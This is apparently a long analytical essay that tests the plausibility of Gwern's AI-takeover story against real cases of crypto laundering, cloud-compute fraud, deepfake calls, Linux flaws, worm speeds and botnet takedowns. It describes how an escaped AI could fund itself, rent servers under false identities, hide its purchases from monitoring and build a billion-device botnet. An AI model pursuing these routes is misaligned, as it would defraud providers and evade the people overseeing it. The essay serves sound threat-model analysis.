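| Resolv, March 2026 | $80m | About $25m | About 30% | The price collapsed during the sale |
| Hyperbridge, April 2026 | $1.2bn | About $237,000 | 0.02% | The pools held very little |
| Clippy's first theft | $600m | "Several hundred million" | At least half, if this means $300m or more | None in the story |

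The comparison with Hyperbridge is unfavorable to Clippy. The Hyperbridge attacker's false coins were only a bridged version of DOT and were sold where that version traded, whereas Clippy's coins are indistinguishable from real ones and can be sold in every market for the currency. Even so, the BNB attacker's $137 million, the largest amount anyone in the table got out, would pay for less than three hours of servers at Clippy's rate.

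Wormhole is the exception because the bridge redeemed the counterfeit tokens, so the thief didn't need buyers. A counterfeiter can thus make as much as Clippy does if somebody has promised to redeem the coins and has the reserves to do it, but the currency in Gwern's story has to be sold on the market.

### How fast thieves launder a large haul

Once Clippy has exchanged its coins for ether or another widely traded currency, market depth is much less of a problem. The Bybit thieves began at that point. *RiskTagger* (2025) lists 401,000 ether among the stolen assets, worth about $1.07 billion, and most of the rest was in tokens that represent ether. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) describes how thieves move such a haul. They scatter it over many accounts and swap the less common tokens for ether, which is easier to sell and harder to freeze. They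 then send it over bridges to other networks, such as Bitcoin's, and through mixers.

The Bybit thieves moved their money quickly. *Bybit Hack Update*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, reports that at least $160 million had passed through illicit channels within 48 hours of the theft on 21 February 2025, and over $400 million by 26 February. By 3 March the thieves had moved all the stolen ether to new addresses. Digital Watch's *Stolen Bybit funds laundered at alarming speed* gives a higher early figure of $614 million in five days. Much of that went through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between networks. Its daily volume rose from an average of $80 million to $580 million, and reached $859 million on 26 February.

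Clippy has to be about ten times faster than the Bybit thieves to pay for its servers. Even on the higher count, the thieves averaged about $5 million an hour. THORChain's record day suggests that the market could absorb several hundred million dollars of ether in one day, so the story's speed is plausible for this stage if Clippy already has the ether.

The Record's *North Koreans finish initial laundering stage after more than $1 billion stolen* describes moving coins to new addresses as a first step before further laundering. The later steps involve people. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* mentions vendors who trade directly with individuals, as well as laundering services run by crime syndicates in China and Southeast Asia. Chainalysis found that North Korean hackers tend to take about 45 days to complete the full cycle after a major theft, according to The Defiant's *DPRK Hackers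 Avoid DeFi Lending Even as On-Chain Laundering Scales*. Data for 2025 from the tracing firm Global Ledger, reported by BeInCrypto, similarly show that thieves made their first transfers faster than before but took longer to cash out.

The laundering business is large enough to handle Clippy's total, but perhaps not by its deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that more than $82 billion in illicit cryptocurrency was laundered in 2025, including $16.1 billion by Chinese-language networks. That averages about $225 million a day for all criminals worldwide. Clippy would need to launder more than that in a single night, without advance notice. It can avoid the slow last stage only if sellers of computing accept cryptocurrency directly, and in Gwern's story it does spend part of the money that way.

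### How much investigators stop

Researchers identified the Bybit thieves' first addresses within 18 minutes, according to the security firm Hacken. Five days after the theft, the FBI published about fifty addresses in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) and asked exchanges, bridges and other services to block them. By then the thieves had spread the money over thousands of addresses on several networks.

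Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 68.57% of the money remained traceable, 27.59% had "gone dark" and 3.84% was frozen, according to ForkLog. Of the $1.4 billion he counted, those shares come to about $960 million, $386 million and $54 million. Communications of the ACM puts the amount frozen or recovered at centralised exchanges at $40 million. "Traceable" means only that investigators can see where the coins are. The owner of an address can still move them, and a seller who doesn't check the coins' history can still accept them.

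The missing part had mostly gone through mixers and then over bridges to informal traders. In *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied 27 cases on Ethereum from 2020 to 2025 and found that launderers almost never use the same address to deposit into a mixer and to withdraw from it. The depositing addresses collect money from many sources, while the withdrawing addresses are short-lived and have little history. These habits break the direct link between deposits and withdrawals, but they are regular enough that investigators can look for them.

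Clippy would have less to fear from freezing than the Bybit thieves did. Exchanges and tracing firms label addresses after a theft becomes public, and for the first day nobody knows that Clippy's coins are counterfeit. Investigators can trace the proceeds once Clippy swaps the coins for a currency with a public ledger, but by Saturday it has begun to spend them. Under 4% of the Bybit proceeds were frozen, even though that theft was the most closely watched of all, which suggests that Clippy would lose far more to the falling price than to freezing.

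### The dispute over identity checks

A critic who replied to the story on LessWrong thought Clippy would fail at this stage for a different reason. He argued that any use of stolen cryptocurrency, even swapping an obscure coin for ether, takes two to five steps, each with its own customer checks. Banks, exchanges and cloud companies, he wrote, examine large transactions and ask for documents and in-person meetings.

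A commenter pointed out that Uniswap and other decentralised exchanges will swap an obscure coin for ether without an identity check. The critic replied that this did not work for sizeable amounts when he last looked. He claimed no expertise in cryptocurrency and considered this his weakest point. He accepted that the plan could work in principle with a large enough liquidity pool.

The Bybit theft has since shown, on a large scale, that the commenter was right about the checks. Allium's *Bybit Hack* traced $386 million of the stolen funds through decentralised services, including $263 million through the exchange PancakeSwap. The thieves reached these services through aggregators, which are programs that search several exchanges for the best price. According to the tracing firm Elliptic, about $200 million more passed through eXch, an exchange that did not ask for identification and later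 shut down.

But those thieves were swapping ether, which has buyers everywhere. For an obscure coin, the critic's second answer, that the amount is the problem, was better than his first, and he gave it up too easily. Hyperbridge's attacker ran into this problem with a billion tokens and no identity check in the way. The commenter himself found it somewhat implausible that anyone could then turn a few hundred million dollars of cryptocurrency into computing power without meeting an identity check somewhere, because a large cloud company would want to know more about a customer with that much ether.

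## Records of rented and fraudulently obtained servers

Real fraudsters have obtained cloud servers in most of the ways that Clippy does, but on a far smaller scale. They have rented machines under stolen names, talked providers into raising their limits, opened free accounts by the tens of thousands and run up bills on other people's accounts. The most expensive fraud with a confirmed total came to about $5.4 million over several months, an amount Clippy would spend in six and a half minutes.

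### Quotas, bills and identity checks

A cloud provider rents out computers over the internet by the hour or by the second. Opening an account usually takes an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and the customer can start a machine within minutes without speaking to anyone. Providers set quotas because thieves can sign up this easily too.

A quota limits how many machines of each type an account may run at one time in a given region. New accounts typically start with a modest number of ordinary machines and few or no GPUs, the graphics processors that run AI models. A customer who wants more has to file a request. Software can approve small increases, but staff review large ones and may ask what the machines are for or refer the customer to a salesperson. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy files requests on all its accounts at once. Even an account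 with a high quota can't rent more machines if other customers are using every suitable one in the region.

Most customers pay after they have used the machines, typically once a month. The provider is in effect lending them computing, up to the limit set by their quota, and "deferred billing" gives them longer to repay. Because the plot lasts a week, a customer with high quotas and a monthly bill could take over the world before the first payment was due. Clippy needs its stolen coins on Saturday only for sellers that require payment in advance or that charge the card whenever the balance passes a set amount.

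Identity checks also get stricter as the account grows. A working card and phone number show only that somebody controls them. A provider may also ask a large customer for company registration papers, a tax number or bank details.

### Ho Jun Jia and Charles Parks

The closest match to Clippy is Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean who rented servers in the name of an American millionaire. *Mined Over Matter* (Yeo, 2024), an article on the Singapore police's website, describes how Ho made counterfeit US driving licences for members of a dark-web forum, who in return let him into a section where he obtained the personal data of 70 people. One of them was the millionaire, Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video-game company Riot Games. Ho used the data to take control of Merrill's online credit card accounts and opened a Gmail account in his name. Between November 2017 and January 2018 he posed as Merrill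 at least 40 times, mainly to get computing power from Google and from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider.

*Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, a 2019 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, alleges that Ho got past the limits by tricking providers into granting his accounts more privileges, more processing power and storage, and deferred billing. He also used the names of a Texas resident and the founder of an Indian technology company. Prosecutors say he was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data. Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud.

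Ho used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning new coins by doing calculations that keep a currency's network running. He mined 1,468 ether and sold 203 of them for almost $350,000, probably in Singapore dollars. Ho had become one of AWS's heaviest users, but an unpaid bill ended his fraud there. According to Yeo, AWS suspended his account in January 2018, after "Merrill" failed to answer repeated emails about payment. Clippy pays its bills, at least while its stolen money lasts, and would not have given itself away like this.

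In March 2022, Ho pleaded guilty to twelve charges in Singapore. The Star's *S’porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022) reports that he was sentenced to ten years in prison that June and that the services he obtained were worth US$5.4 million.

From January to August 2021, Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, similarly registered numerous accounts with two cloud providers. He used a variety of names and email addresses, some of them belonging to businesses he called MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024) adds that he obtained higher service levels and deferred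 billing, and deflected the providers' questions about his data usage and growing debts.

Parks obtained more than $3.5 million of computing and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions, and he was arrested in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, reports that he was sentenced in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

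Parks got less than 30 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing. Mining on rented servers at those prices made sense only if somebody else was paying, which explains why so many of these cases involve miners. Like Clippy, miners want many machines, of almost any type, for work that they can split into separate pieces.

The two cases are good precedents for the method. Each man got his limits raised by telling a company a story that it never properly checked. But both took months, and Parks was already facing questions when his usage averaged about $600 an hour across all his accounts.

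### Free accounts and stolen logins

Clippy also gets some free research computing, which Gwern calls an "odd lucky find". Real thieves have sought free computing much more systematically. Many companies give programmers a small amount of processing time to try a service or test their code. Each account's share is worth very little, so a thief needs thousands of accounts.

DeVault (2021), in *Cryptocurrency is a disaster*, describes how this affected the companies involved. He runs SourceHut, a site where programmers store and test their code. Over several months, he wrote, miners had abused every service he knew of that offered free processing, and engineers across the industry had spent thousands of hours fighting them. In response, SourceHut limited its testing service to paying accounts from 1 May 2021, which affected about half of the service's users.

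The best-measured campaign is PurpleUrchin, run by a group based in South Africa. In *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the group's activity back to August 2019. Unit 42 found that the group had created more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku, a service that hosts applications. At the peak in November 2022, the group's software opened three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a rate of 4,300 to 7,200 a day.

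PurpleUrchin also ran up bills with fake or possibly stolen credit cards and left them unpaid. One of the largest balances Unit 42 saw was $190, although it suspected that others were much larger. If all 130,000 accounts had left $190 unpaid, the total would have been about $25 million, which Clippy spends in half an hour. The campaign shows that software can open accounts faster than any person could, as Clippy needs to do. But accounts opened this way have the lowest limits, and raising those limits is harder than opening the accounts.

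An account that its owner has used for years is more useful to a thief, because the owner may already have persuaded the provider to raise the quota. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes attackers who used customers' stolen login details from 2 November 2025. Their mining software was running within ten minutes of the break-in. They created 14 groups of servers, each starting with 20 machines and able to grow to 999. The total was 280 machines at the start and could reach almost 14,000 if the victim's quota allowed it. The attackers checked the quota first, then tried to use all of it.

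The speed is about right for Clippy, which has only a weekend. But AWS engineers caught the campaign by noticing the same techniques in several customers' accounts and concluding that one group was behind them. An AI that used one method on thousands of accounts would leave the same kind of pattern unless it varied its approach.

Stolen accounts can also supply very many machines over time. In January 2024 police in Ukraine arrested a 29-year-old man from Mykolaiv who, according to SecurityWeek, had broken into more than 1,500 accounts since 2021 by using software to guess passwords. Bitdefender reports that he allegedly used hacked accounts to create a million virtual servers and mined more than $2 million of cryptocurrency. A virtual server is a share of a real machine that behaves like a separate computer, and a thief can create and discard many of them in a day. The mining brought in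 about $2 per server, so most of them must have been very small or very short-lived. The cloud provider contacted Europol, the European Union's police agency, in January 2023, at least a year after he started.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that intruders relied mostly on weak or missing credentials and badly configured systems in the first half of 2025, but increasingly exploited unpatched flaws in third-party software in the second half. Coin miners were among the intruders who made this change. Finding such flaws is Clippy's greatest strength, so it might not have to rent all its servers.

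Criminals also steal access to online AI services. The security firm Sysdig, which named the practice "LLMjacking" in 2024, estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of stealing customers' keys to its AI services and reselling the access. These thefts are a poor precedent for the story because the thief can use the provider's model but can't install a different one, and Clippy needs machines that can run its own weights.

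### Documents, meetings and a face on the screen

The LessWrong critic who doubted that Clippy could cash in its coins also expected it to be unable to rent servers, because sellers would demand the same documents and meetings. He added that only a few small sellers accept cryptocurrency. He allowed that an AI might get past this step, but thought it so hard that Gwern should not have skipped it.

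Another reader answered that if he were trapped in a computer, he would set up a company, do the emails and video calls himself, and hire people to attend the meetings. He argued that no provider would turn away a customer for sending its technical chief to a sales meeting instead of its owner. A third reader added that creating fake identities and recruiting unwitting helpers were a key part of any such takeover, and that language models already wrote almost well enough to do it.

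The court cases mostly support the answer. Ho sent emails under another man's name, Parks invented a training company, and each got millions of dollars' worth of computing. The checks the critic describes may well apply to larger accounts, but a front company with real employees could pass many of them.

The front company can't start work on Saturday morning. It has to register, open a bank account and hire people, and few of the sales and credit staff it needs to convince will be at their desks before Monday. A patient AI could prepare all this over months, but Clippy gets its money on Friday night and is spending at full speed by Sunday, so the lack of time is a bigger obstacle than the paperwork.

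Clippy's best way around this is to use resellers and human go-betweens. A reseller buys computing from a provider and rents it to customers, so it already has an account, a payment history and a quota. The provider may not know who those customers are. But a reseller's quota is sized for its usual business, and a new customer who wanted all of it at once would surprise the reseller too.

US law does not require cloud companies to check customers as thoroughly as banks must. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same, but it had not put the rule into force by the end of 2025. The checks therefore depended mostly on each company's own policy and its fear of unpaid bills. The rule might not have stopped Ho anyway, because he posed as an American and it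 would have applied to him only if the provider had discovered that he was foreign.

Fraudsters can now fake video calls. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video conference with fake versions of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million ($25 million). According to the Hong Kong police, the fakes mostly gave instructions and hardly conversed with him.

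Clippy's call is harder than the Arup fraud in one way, because Clippy has to chat with a salesperson about webcams and office furniture. It is easier in other ways, partly because the Arup fraudsters had to imitate people the victim knew, while the salesperson has never met the customer and will accept any convincing face. The salesperson is also paid to make sales, and is only being asked to let a customer spend more money.

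### What $50 million an hour would buy

At $50 million an hour, Clippy would spend $1.2 billion in a day and $438 billion in a year. If "several hundred million dollars" means $300 million, its money would last six hours. The half a billion dollars that its copies steal later on Sunday would last another ten hours.

| Case | Computing obtained without paying | Time Clippy would need to spend as much |
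|---|---|---|
| Ho Jun Jia, 2017 to 2018 | $5.4m | 6.5 minutes |
| Charles Parks, 2021 | Over $3.5m | About 4 minutes |
| The Mykolaiv suspect, from 2021 | Perhaps $7m, if mining paid him as badly as it paid Parks | About 8 minutes |
| PurpleUrchin, 2019 to 2022 | About $25m in unpaid bills, if every account owed $190 | Half an hour |

The whole cloud industry is a better comparison. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, put world spending on cloud infrastructure at about $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Three months at Clippy's rate would cost about $109 billion, roughly what all the world's customers spent that quarter. If the market had since doubled, Clippy's rentals would still make up about half of it.

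Clippy wants the machines for only a few hours, but that doesn't make them much easier to get. No provider can build a data centre for one weekend, so Clippy can get only machines that are already idle. Providers keep some spare capacity for busy periods and rent it out cheaply on condition that they can take it back at short notice. The rest is in use or promised to other customers. Clippy is therefore limited by the supply of idle machines, rather than by a falling price as it was when it sold its coins.

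The number of GPUs supports the same conclusion. In 2025, an Nvidia H100, a common processor for AI work, rented for roughly $2 to $4 an hour. At $2.50, Clippy's budget would pay for 20 million of them. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had shipped only about 4 million chips of the H100's entire generation.

The figure could still be possible in "A.D. 20XX", because the cloud market may be much larger by then. It depends on how much of that market Clippy could find idle. If a tenth of the world's cloud capacity were free that weekend, the market would have to be worth about $4.4 trillion a year for Clippy to spend $50 million an hour. At 25% annual growth, the 2025 market would reach that size in a little over ten years. If only a fiftieth were free, the market would have to be worth $22 trillion a year, which would take nearly 18 years. Growth that fast may not last, but one could assume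 it in a story set in the 2040s.

Even in a larger market, Clippy would still have to persuade people. If Ho ran up his $5.4 million over the three months to January 2018, he averaged about $2,500 an hour, and Clippy would need 20,000 accounts running at that rate. An AI could write all the emails and appear on thousands of video calls at once, but each call also needs a person on the other end. If every account took one half-hour call, the providers' staff would have to spend 10,000 hours on calls on a Saturday.

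The story's setting makes such a purchase harder to hide. Under the Taipei Entente, anyone planning a very large training run has to give a month's notice, and Gwern notes that Clippy's computing goes far beyond the threshold. He also writes that Google can no longer buy $130 million of GPUs without anyone knowing. With hardware watched this closely, someone ought to notice when customers suddenly rent everything available. Clippy's best protection is to spread the orders over many sellers, each of which sees only its own part, and in the story nobody puts the parts together until Wednesday.

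The plot could work with much less than $50 million an hour, which Gwern says is more than Clippy needs. The servers give Clippy more than 100 times its previous computing power, but he doesn't say how much it had on Friday. If its first break-ins gave it 100 servers with eight GPUs each, a hundredfold increase would take 80,000 GPUs. At $2.50 an hour each, they would cost $200,000 an hour. At that rate $300 million would last about two months, and 80 accounts as busy as Ho's would be enough. Finding 80,000 idle GPUs in one weekend would still have been difficult in 2025, but Clippy doesn't need a particular type of machine, and it could take some of them from hacked accounts instead of renting them.

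## Records of worms and botnets: could a billion devices be taken?

Clippy rents servers as a step towards a botnet of a billion machines. Criminals have built worms that spread across the internet in minutes and botnets of more than 10 million devices, but never a network that spread that fast and grew that large. The largest botnet on record had roughly a fiftieth as many machines as Clippy's.

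### Dirty Pipe, a flaw for intruders already inside

In April 2021 a customer of CM4all, a web-hosting company, complained about log files (records of visits to a website) that would not decompress. Max Kellermann recalls in *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* that he repaired the file by hand and soon forgot about it. Similar complaints kept arriving. When he finally searched the whole disk, he found 37 damaged files from three months, 17 of them from the last day of a month. All ended in the same eight wrong bytes, which matched the output of a program that had no permission to change the files.

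By 19 February 2022, nearly ten months after the first complaint, he had traced the fault to the Linux kernel. Once he could reproduce it, he needed 17 tests to find the responsible change among 185,011, because each test ruled out about half of the remaining changes. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy turns a bug report into a working attack in part of a Sunday.

Dirty Pipe let any program on a machine overwrite files that it had permission only to read. Some of those files determine who controls the machine, so an intruder with an ordinary account could become its administrator. The change could affect only the copy of the file in memory, in which case it disappeared at the next restart and left nothing on the disk for investigators to find.

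Linux versions from 5.8, released in 2020, had the flaw until the developers fixed it on 23 February 2022. The underlying mistake dated from 2016 but did no harm until a later change to nearby code. Older versions such as 4.19 were safe. This is a problem for the story, because cheap connected devices often run kernels that are many years old, and Android phones usually keep the kernel series they shipped with. Kellermann reproduced the flaw on a Pixel 6, a Google phone released a few months earlier, but most phones in use were too old to have it. Gwern's fictional version must be far more widespread, which is possible in a future where programmers have been checking Linux for over 40 years.

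Dirty Pipe also works only for local attackers, according to the security company Rapid7, meaning people who can already run a program on the machine. Clippy adds an account with a harmless-looking name to each device and then logs in. Gwern doesn't explain how it gets enough access to a billion devices to add the accounts. Clippy would need a second flaw, stolen passwords or an app that people install themselves.

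### Log4Shell, a flaw for outsiders

Gwern's story does include a better model for the way in, since Clippy hopes for a flaw like Log4Shell. That flaw was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. Until December 2021, an outsider who got a certain kind of text into a log could make Log4j fetch and run a program of the outsider's choosing. Software constantly logs what strangers send it, so a request for a web page or a chat message in Minecraft could be enough.

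The flaw had existed since 2013. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it in late November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, later found signs of attacks as early as 1 December. The security firm Check Point counted more than 800,000 attempts to exploit the flaw in the first 72 hours of the public outbreak. American officials estimated that hundreds of millions of devices were exposed.

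Some of those attempts came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines. No large worm followed, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in July 2022 that attackers had used the Log4j flaw less than many experts had expected. One likely reason is that Log4j is part of thousands of programs that log different things, so an attack on one may fail on another. The board still thought vulnerable copies would remain in service for a decade or longer.

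An attacker could have entered through Log4Shell and taken full control with Dirty Pipe, but only on machines that had both flaws. Most of those would have been company servers, which are far fewer than phones and household gadgets.

### Which billion devices?

The main clue to what Clippy's devices are comes from Gwern's figure of more than 100 million "discrete GPUs" a year, the separate graphics processors found in gaming PCs. Jon Peddie Research counted about 49 million graphics cards for desktop computers in 2021 and about 35 million in 2024. Laptops with separate GPUs add tens of millions, so Gwern's figure is plausible for a good year but high for a typical one.

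Few of these machines run Linux. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, found in late 2025 that about 3% of the users it surveyed had Linux and about 95% had Windows. If owners keep a GPU for six years and factories do make 100 million a year, 600 million would be in use. Three percent of that is 18 million, under 2% of what Clippy needs. This estimate is generous, because many Linux players use Valve's handheld console, which has no separate GPU.

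Data centres add to the total, since most of their GPUs run under Linux. But Nvidia ships only millions of these GPUs a year, and their owners employ people to update and watch them. Very large numbers of small connected devices, such as cameras and routers, also run Linux, but they rarely have a GPU worth hijacking.

Most of the billion devices therefore have to be phones, which Gwern mentions a few paragraphs later as hosts for the smallest copies. Android is built on Linux, and Google said in 2021 that more than 3 billion Android devices were active. In 2015 the security firm Zimperium estimated that 950 million Android devices were vulnerable to Stagefright, a group of flaws that an attacker could exploit by sending a multimedia message. No worm took over those devices, so Stagefright is a precedent only for the number that could be exposed at once.

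### How fast a worm can spread

The fastest large worm on record is Slammer, also called Sapphire, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. Code Red, a 2001 worm, infected over 359,000 machines in a day, but the number infected took about 37 minutes to double.

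Slammer spread quickly because the whole program was only 376 bytes long and fitted into one packet, the smallest unit of internet traffic. An infected machine could send it to a random address and move on without waiting for a reply. Each machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average. After three minutes the copies were using so much network capacity that they slowed each other down.

Taking a billion devices in 15 minutes requires slower growth than Slammer's early spread. Growing from one machine to a billion takes about 30 doublings, because 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. At Slammer's early pace of one doubling every 8.5 seconds, that would take a little over four minutes. To finish in 15 minutes, Clippy's worm has to double only every 30 seconds. Real growth slows towards the end, when most attempts hit machines the worm already has, but Clippy would still have plenty of time.

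The 15 minutes look like an allusion to the "Warhol worm", which researchers described in 2002 and named after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame. Bradner (2003) recalled that readers had doubted the idea until the Slammer worm showed it was realistic. The Warhol worm researchers also imagined a "flash worm", which carries a list of vulnerable machines instead of trying random addresses. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) simulated one that reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Gwern also calls Clippy's worm a flash worm, and jokes that its 15 minutes were "rather sedate".

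Internet capacity wouldn't be an obstacle either if the first program were small. Sending one megabyte to each of a billion devices in 15 minutes takes an average of about 9 terabits a second. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026) reports that two related botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, produced 31.4 terabits a second for 35 seconds in November 2025 while trying to knock a target offline. Delivering large models to all the devices would take far longer.

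The harder problem is reaching the devices. Slammer's victims all ran the same Microsoft software and accepted packets from any computer on the internet. Most phones and home computers sit behind a router or mobile network that blocks unrequested incoming connections. Many also share an address, because IPv4, the older system that Slammer searched, has only about 4.3 billion. A worm for a billion mixed devices would need ways past these barriers and versions for many processors and operating systems.

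If Clippy solved that problem, defenders could not react in time. Moore and colleagues found that many networks began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, long after it had infected nearly every machine it could. They also wrote that a worm that stopped spreading after ten minutes might take hours or days to identify, and that some infected machines might never be found. Slammer drew attention by disrupting cash machines and flights, but Clippy's worm is less disruptive, and researchers are only beginning to analyse it on Monday.

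### How large botnets have grown

The largest recent botnets spread differently from Slammer. Their operators mostly got the software onto devices through apps or through the manufacturer. Many of these botnets are "residential proxy" networks, which rent out household internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from somebody's home.

In May 2026 Dutch authorities shut down a botnet of at least 17 million devices, as TechRadar's *17 million strong botnet of compromised devices dismantled by Dutch authorities* reports. The authorities did not name it, but Dutch press reports identified it as Asocks, a proxy service that researchers had earlier linked to about two dozen free Android apps. Asocks advertised only about 7 million addresses, according to Tech Times' *Botnet Takedown Dismantled 200 Servers* (2026). Both figures could be right if many infected devices were switched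 off or shared an address.

*Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs 2026) describes XCPE, a botnet of TV boxes whose manufacturer supplied the malicious software. Google requires manufacturers to pass compatibility and security tests, but this one found a way to load the software when the owner first switched the box on. Because the software comes with the product, a botnet of this kind can grow only as fast as people buy the product.

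| Network | Size | Main devices | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Windows servers and PCs with Microsoft's database software | 74,856 addresses that sent out the worm in its first 30 minutes |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Several million | Windows computers | Addresses that contacted websites under defenders' control |
| Mirai, 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | Cameras, video recorders and routers | Addresses that probed unused parts of the internet |
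| 911 S5, shut down in 2024 | Over 19 million | Windows computers | Addresses linked to the network over its lifetime |
| BADBOX 2.0, 2025 | Over 10 million | Cheap Android TV boxes and similar devices | Google's estimate of infected devices |
| Kimwolf, 2025 to 2026 | Over 2 million | Android TVs and TV boxes | Investigators' estimate of infected devices |
| The Dutch case, 2026 | At least 17 million | Phones, routers and other connected devices | Investigators' figure for infected devices |
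| XCPE, 2026 | Over 1.3 million | Android TV boxes | Google's estimate, which one investigator thinks far too low |

Clippy's billion devices are more than 50 times the largest number in the table, which counts IP addresses rather than machines. A home's IP address can change from day to day, so one computer may appear as dozens of addresses over the years. Several computers behind one router may also appear as a single address. Investigators who intercepted the Andromeda botnet's traffic logged about 2 million addresses in 48 hours, according to ITPro's *Task force silences massive Andromeda botnet*. Even over two days, the number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of computers.

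Lifetime totals exaggerate a botnet's size much more. Kapko (2026) reported in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that the Sality botnet had infected more than 11 million devices. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) attributes a similar figure to Europol, but as a count of addresses over the botnet's lifetime. The operator had access to at most a million machines at the peak and little more than 15,000 by the takedown. SocksEscort, another proxy network, infected 369,000 devices over 16 years, but Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026) puts its size in February 2026 at about 8,000 routers.

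Clippy needs its nodes at the same time, so the number active in one week is the fairer comparison. By that measure the gap is probably more than 50-fold. It widens further because a proxy needs only an internet connection, so a TV box or a router works well as one without having the computing power Clippy is looking for.

### What takedowns achieve, and whether worms ever die

Defenders usually attack a botnet's controls instead of cleaning each machine. In the Dutch case, the hosting company took all 200 of the network's control servers offline. Tech Times notes that the malicious software stayed on the devices, where a new operator might be able to use it.

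The Sality botnet had no central servers to seize. Each infected machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026) explains how the security company CrowdStrike used these checks to replace the entries with its own computers. Firewalls kept CrowdStrike from contacting most of the machines directly, so it waited for them to connect. Once their lists had been replaced, the machines could no longer receive the operator's orders.

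Investigators can sometimes remove the software as well. In 2023, American and European authorities took over Qakbot, a botnet with more than 700,000 victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced that they were deleting the malware from the infected computers. But the department later said that the alleged leader went on supplying criminal gangs by other methods.

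Takedowns therefore work, but seldom quickly. Europol had supported action against Sality since 2017, nine years before it succeeded, and the Dutch investigation took months. In Gwern's story, people link the botnet to the other hacks on Wednesday and start to act on Thursday. An operation like the one against Sality might also fail against Clippæ. Such an operation cuts machines off from their orders, but some of Clippæ's nodes could decide for themselves what to do next. They would still lose contact with one another, which matters if they have to work together.

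Gwern is mostly right that old worms never vanish. Conficker was still on hundreds of thousands of computers about a decade after it appeared. In TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*, CrowdStrike explains that Sality attached itself to ordinary program files and spread whenever somebody copied one, so it kept regenerating without its operator's help.

But survival is a much smaller achievement than control, and Sality had lost over 98% of its peak size before the takedown. To be "de facto immortal", as Gwern claims, Clippæ also need hosts that can store them. One forgotten camera can keep a worm of a few kilobytes alive, but it could not hold the original 50-terabyte Clippy, or even a half-terabyte copy compressed to 1% of that size.

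### Have rivals already taken the easy machines?

The critic who replied to the story on LessWrong asked why he and his readers weren't running botnets themselves. He wrote that ethics wouldn't stop him and that he would try it for fun if it were easy. He answered that people with more time and skill had already infected the easy machines, so a newcomer would have to compete with a thousand other botnets. He also argued that thousands of specialised programs would find new flaws long before a general AI could, so he expected every useful device to be either infected or patched by then.

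He applied the same reasoning to Linux, arguing that so many people and computers search it for flaws that any remaining ones should be minor and hard to profit from. He gave Spectre, a weakness in processors, as an example.

A commenter replied that part of the security industry finds flaws to sell to governments, which keep them secret so that nobody fixes them. He cited Zerodium, which bought such flaws, and argued that there was no comparable economic incentive to repair them. He added that an AI able to break into a system might need more resources to repair it, and that the defenders might not have that AI or think it worth running. Another commenter found it somewhat implausible that one engineer could train Clippy in a world without many specialised rivals, unless the story's regulations had prevented them.

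Both flaws in the story's background are evidence against the critic's view of Linux and other well-studied software. Dirty Pipe was exploitable for about a year and a half before a man found it while trying to explain some corrupted log files. Log4Shell was serious and easy to exploit, yet it went unreported for eight years. Someone may have known of either flaw earlier and kept quiet, but that would support the commenter.

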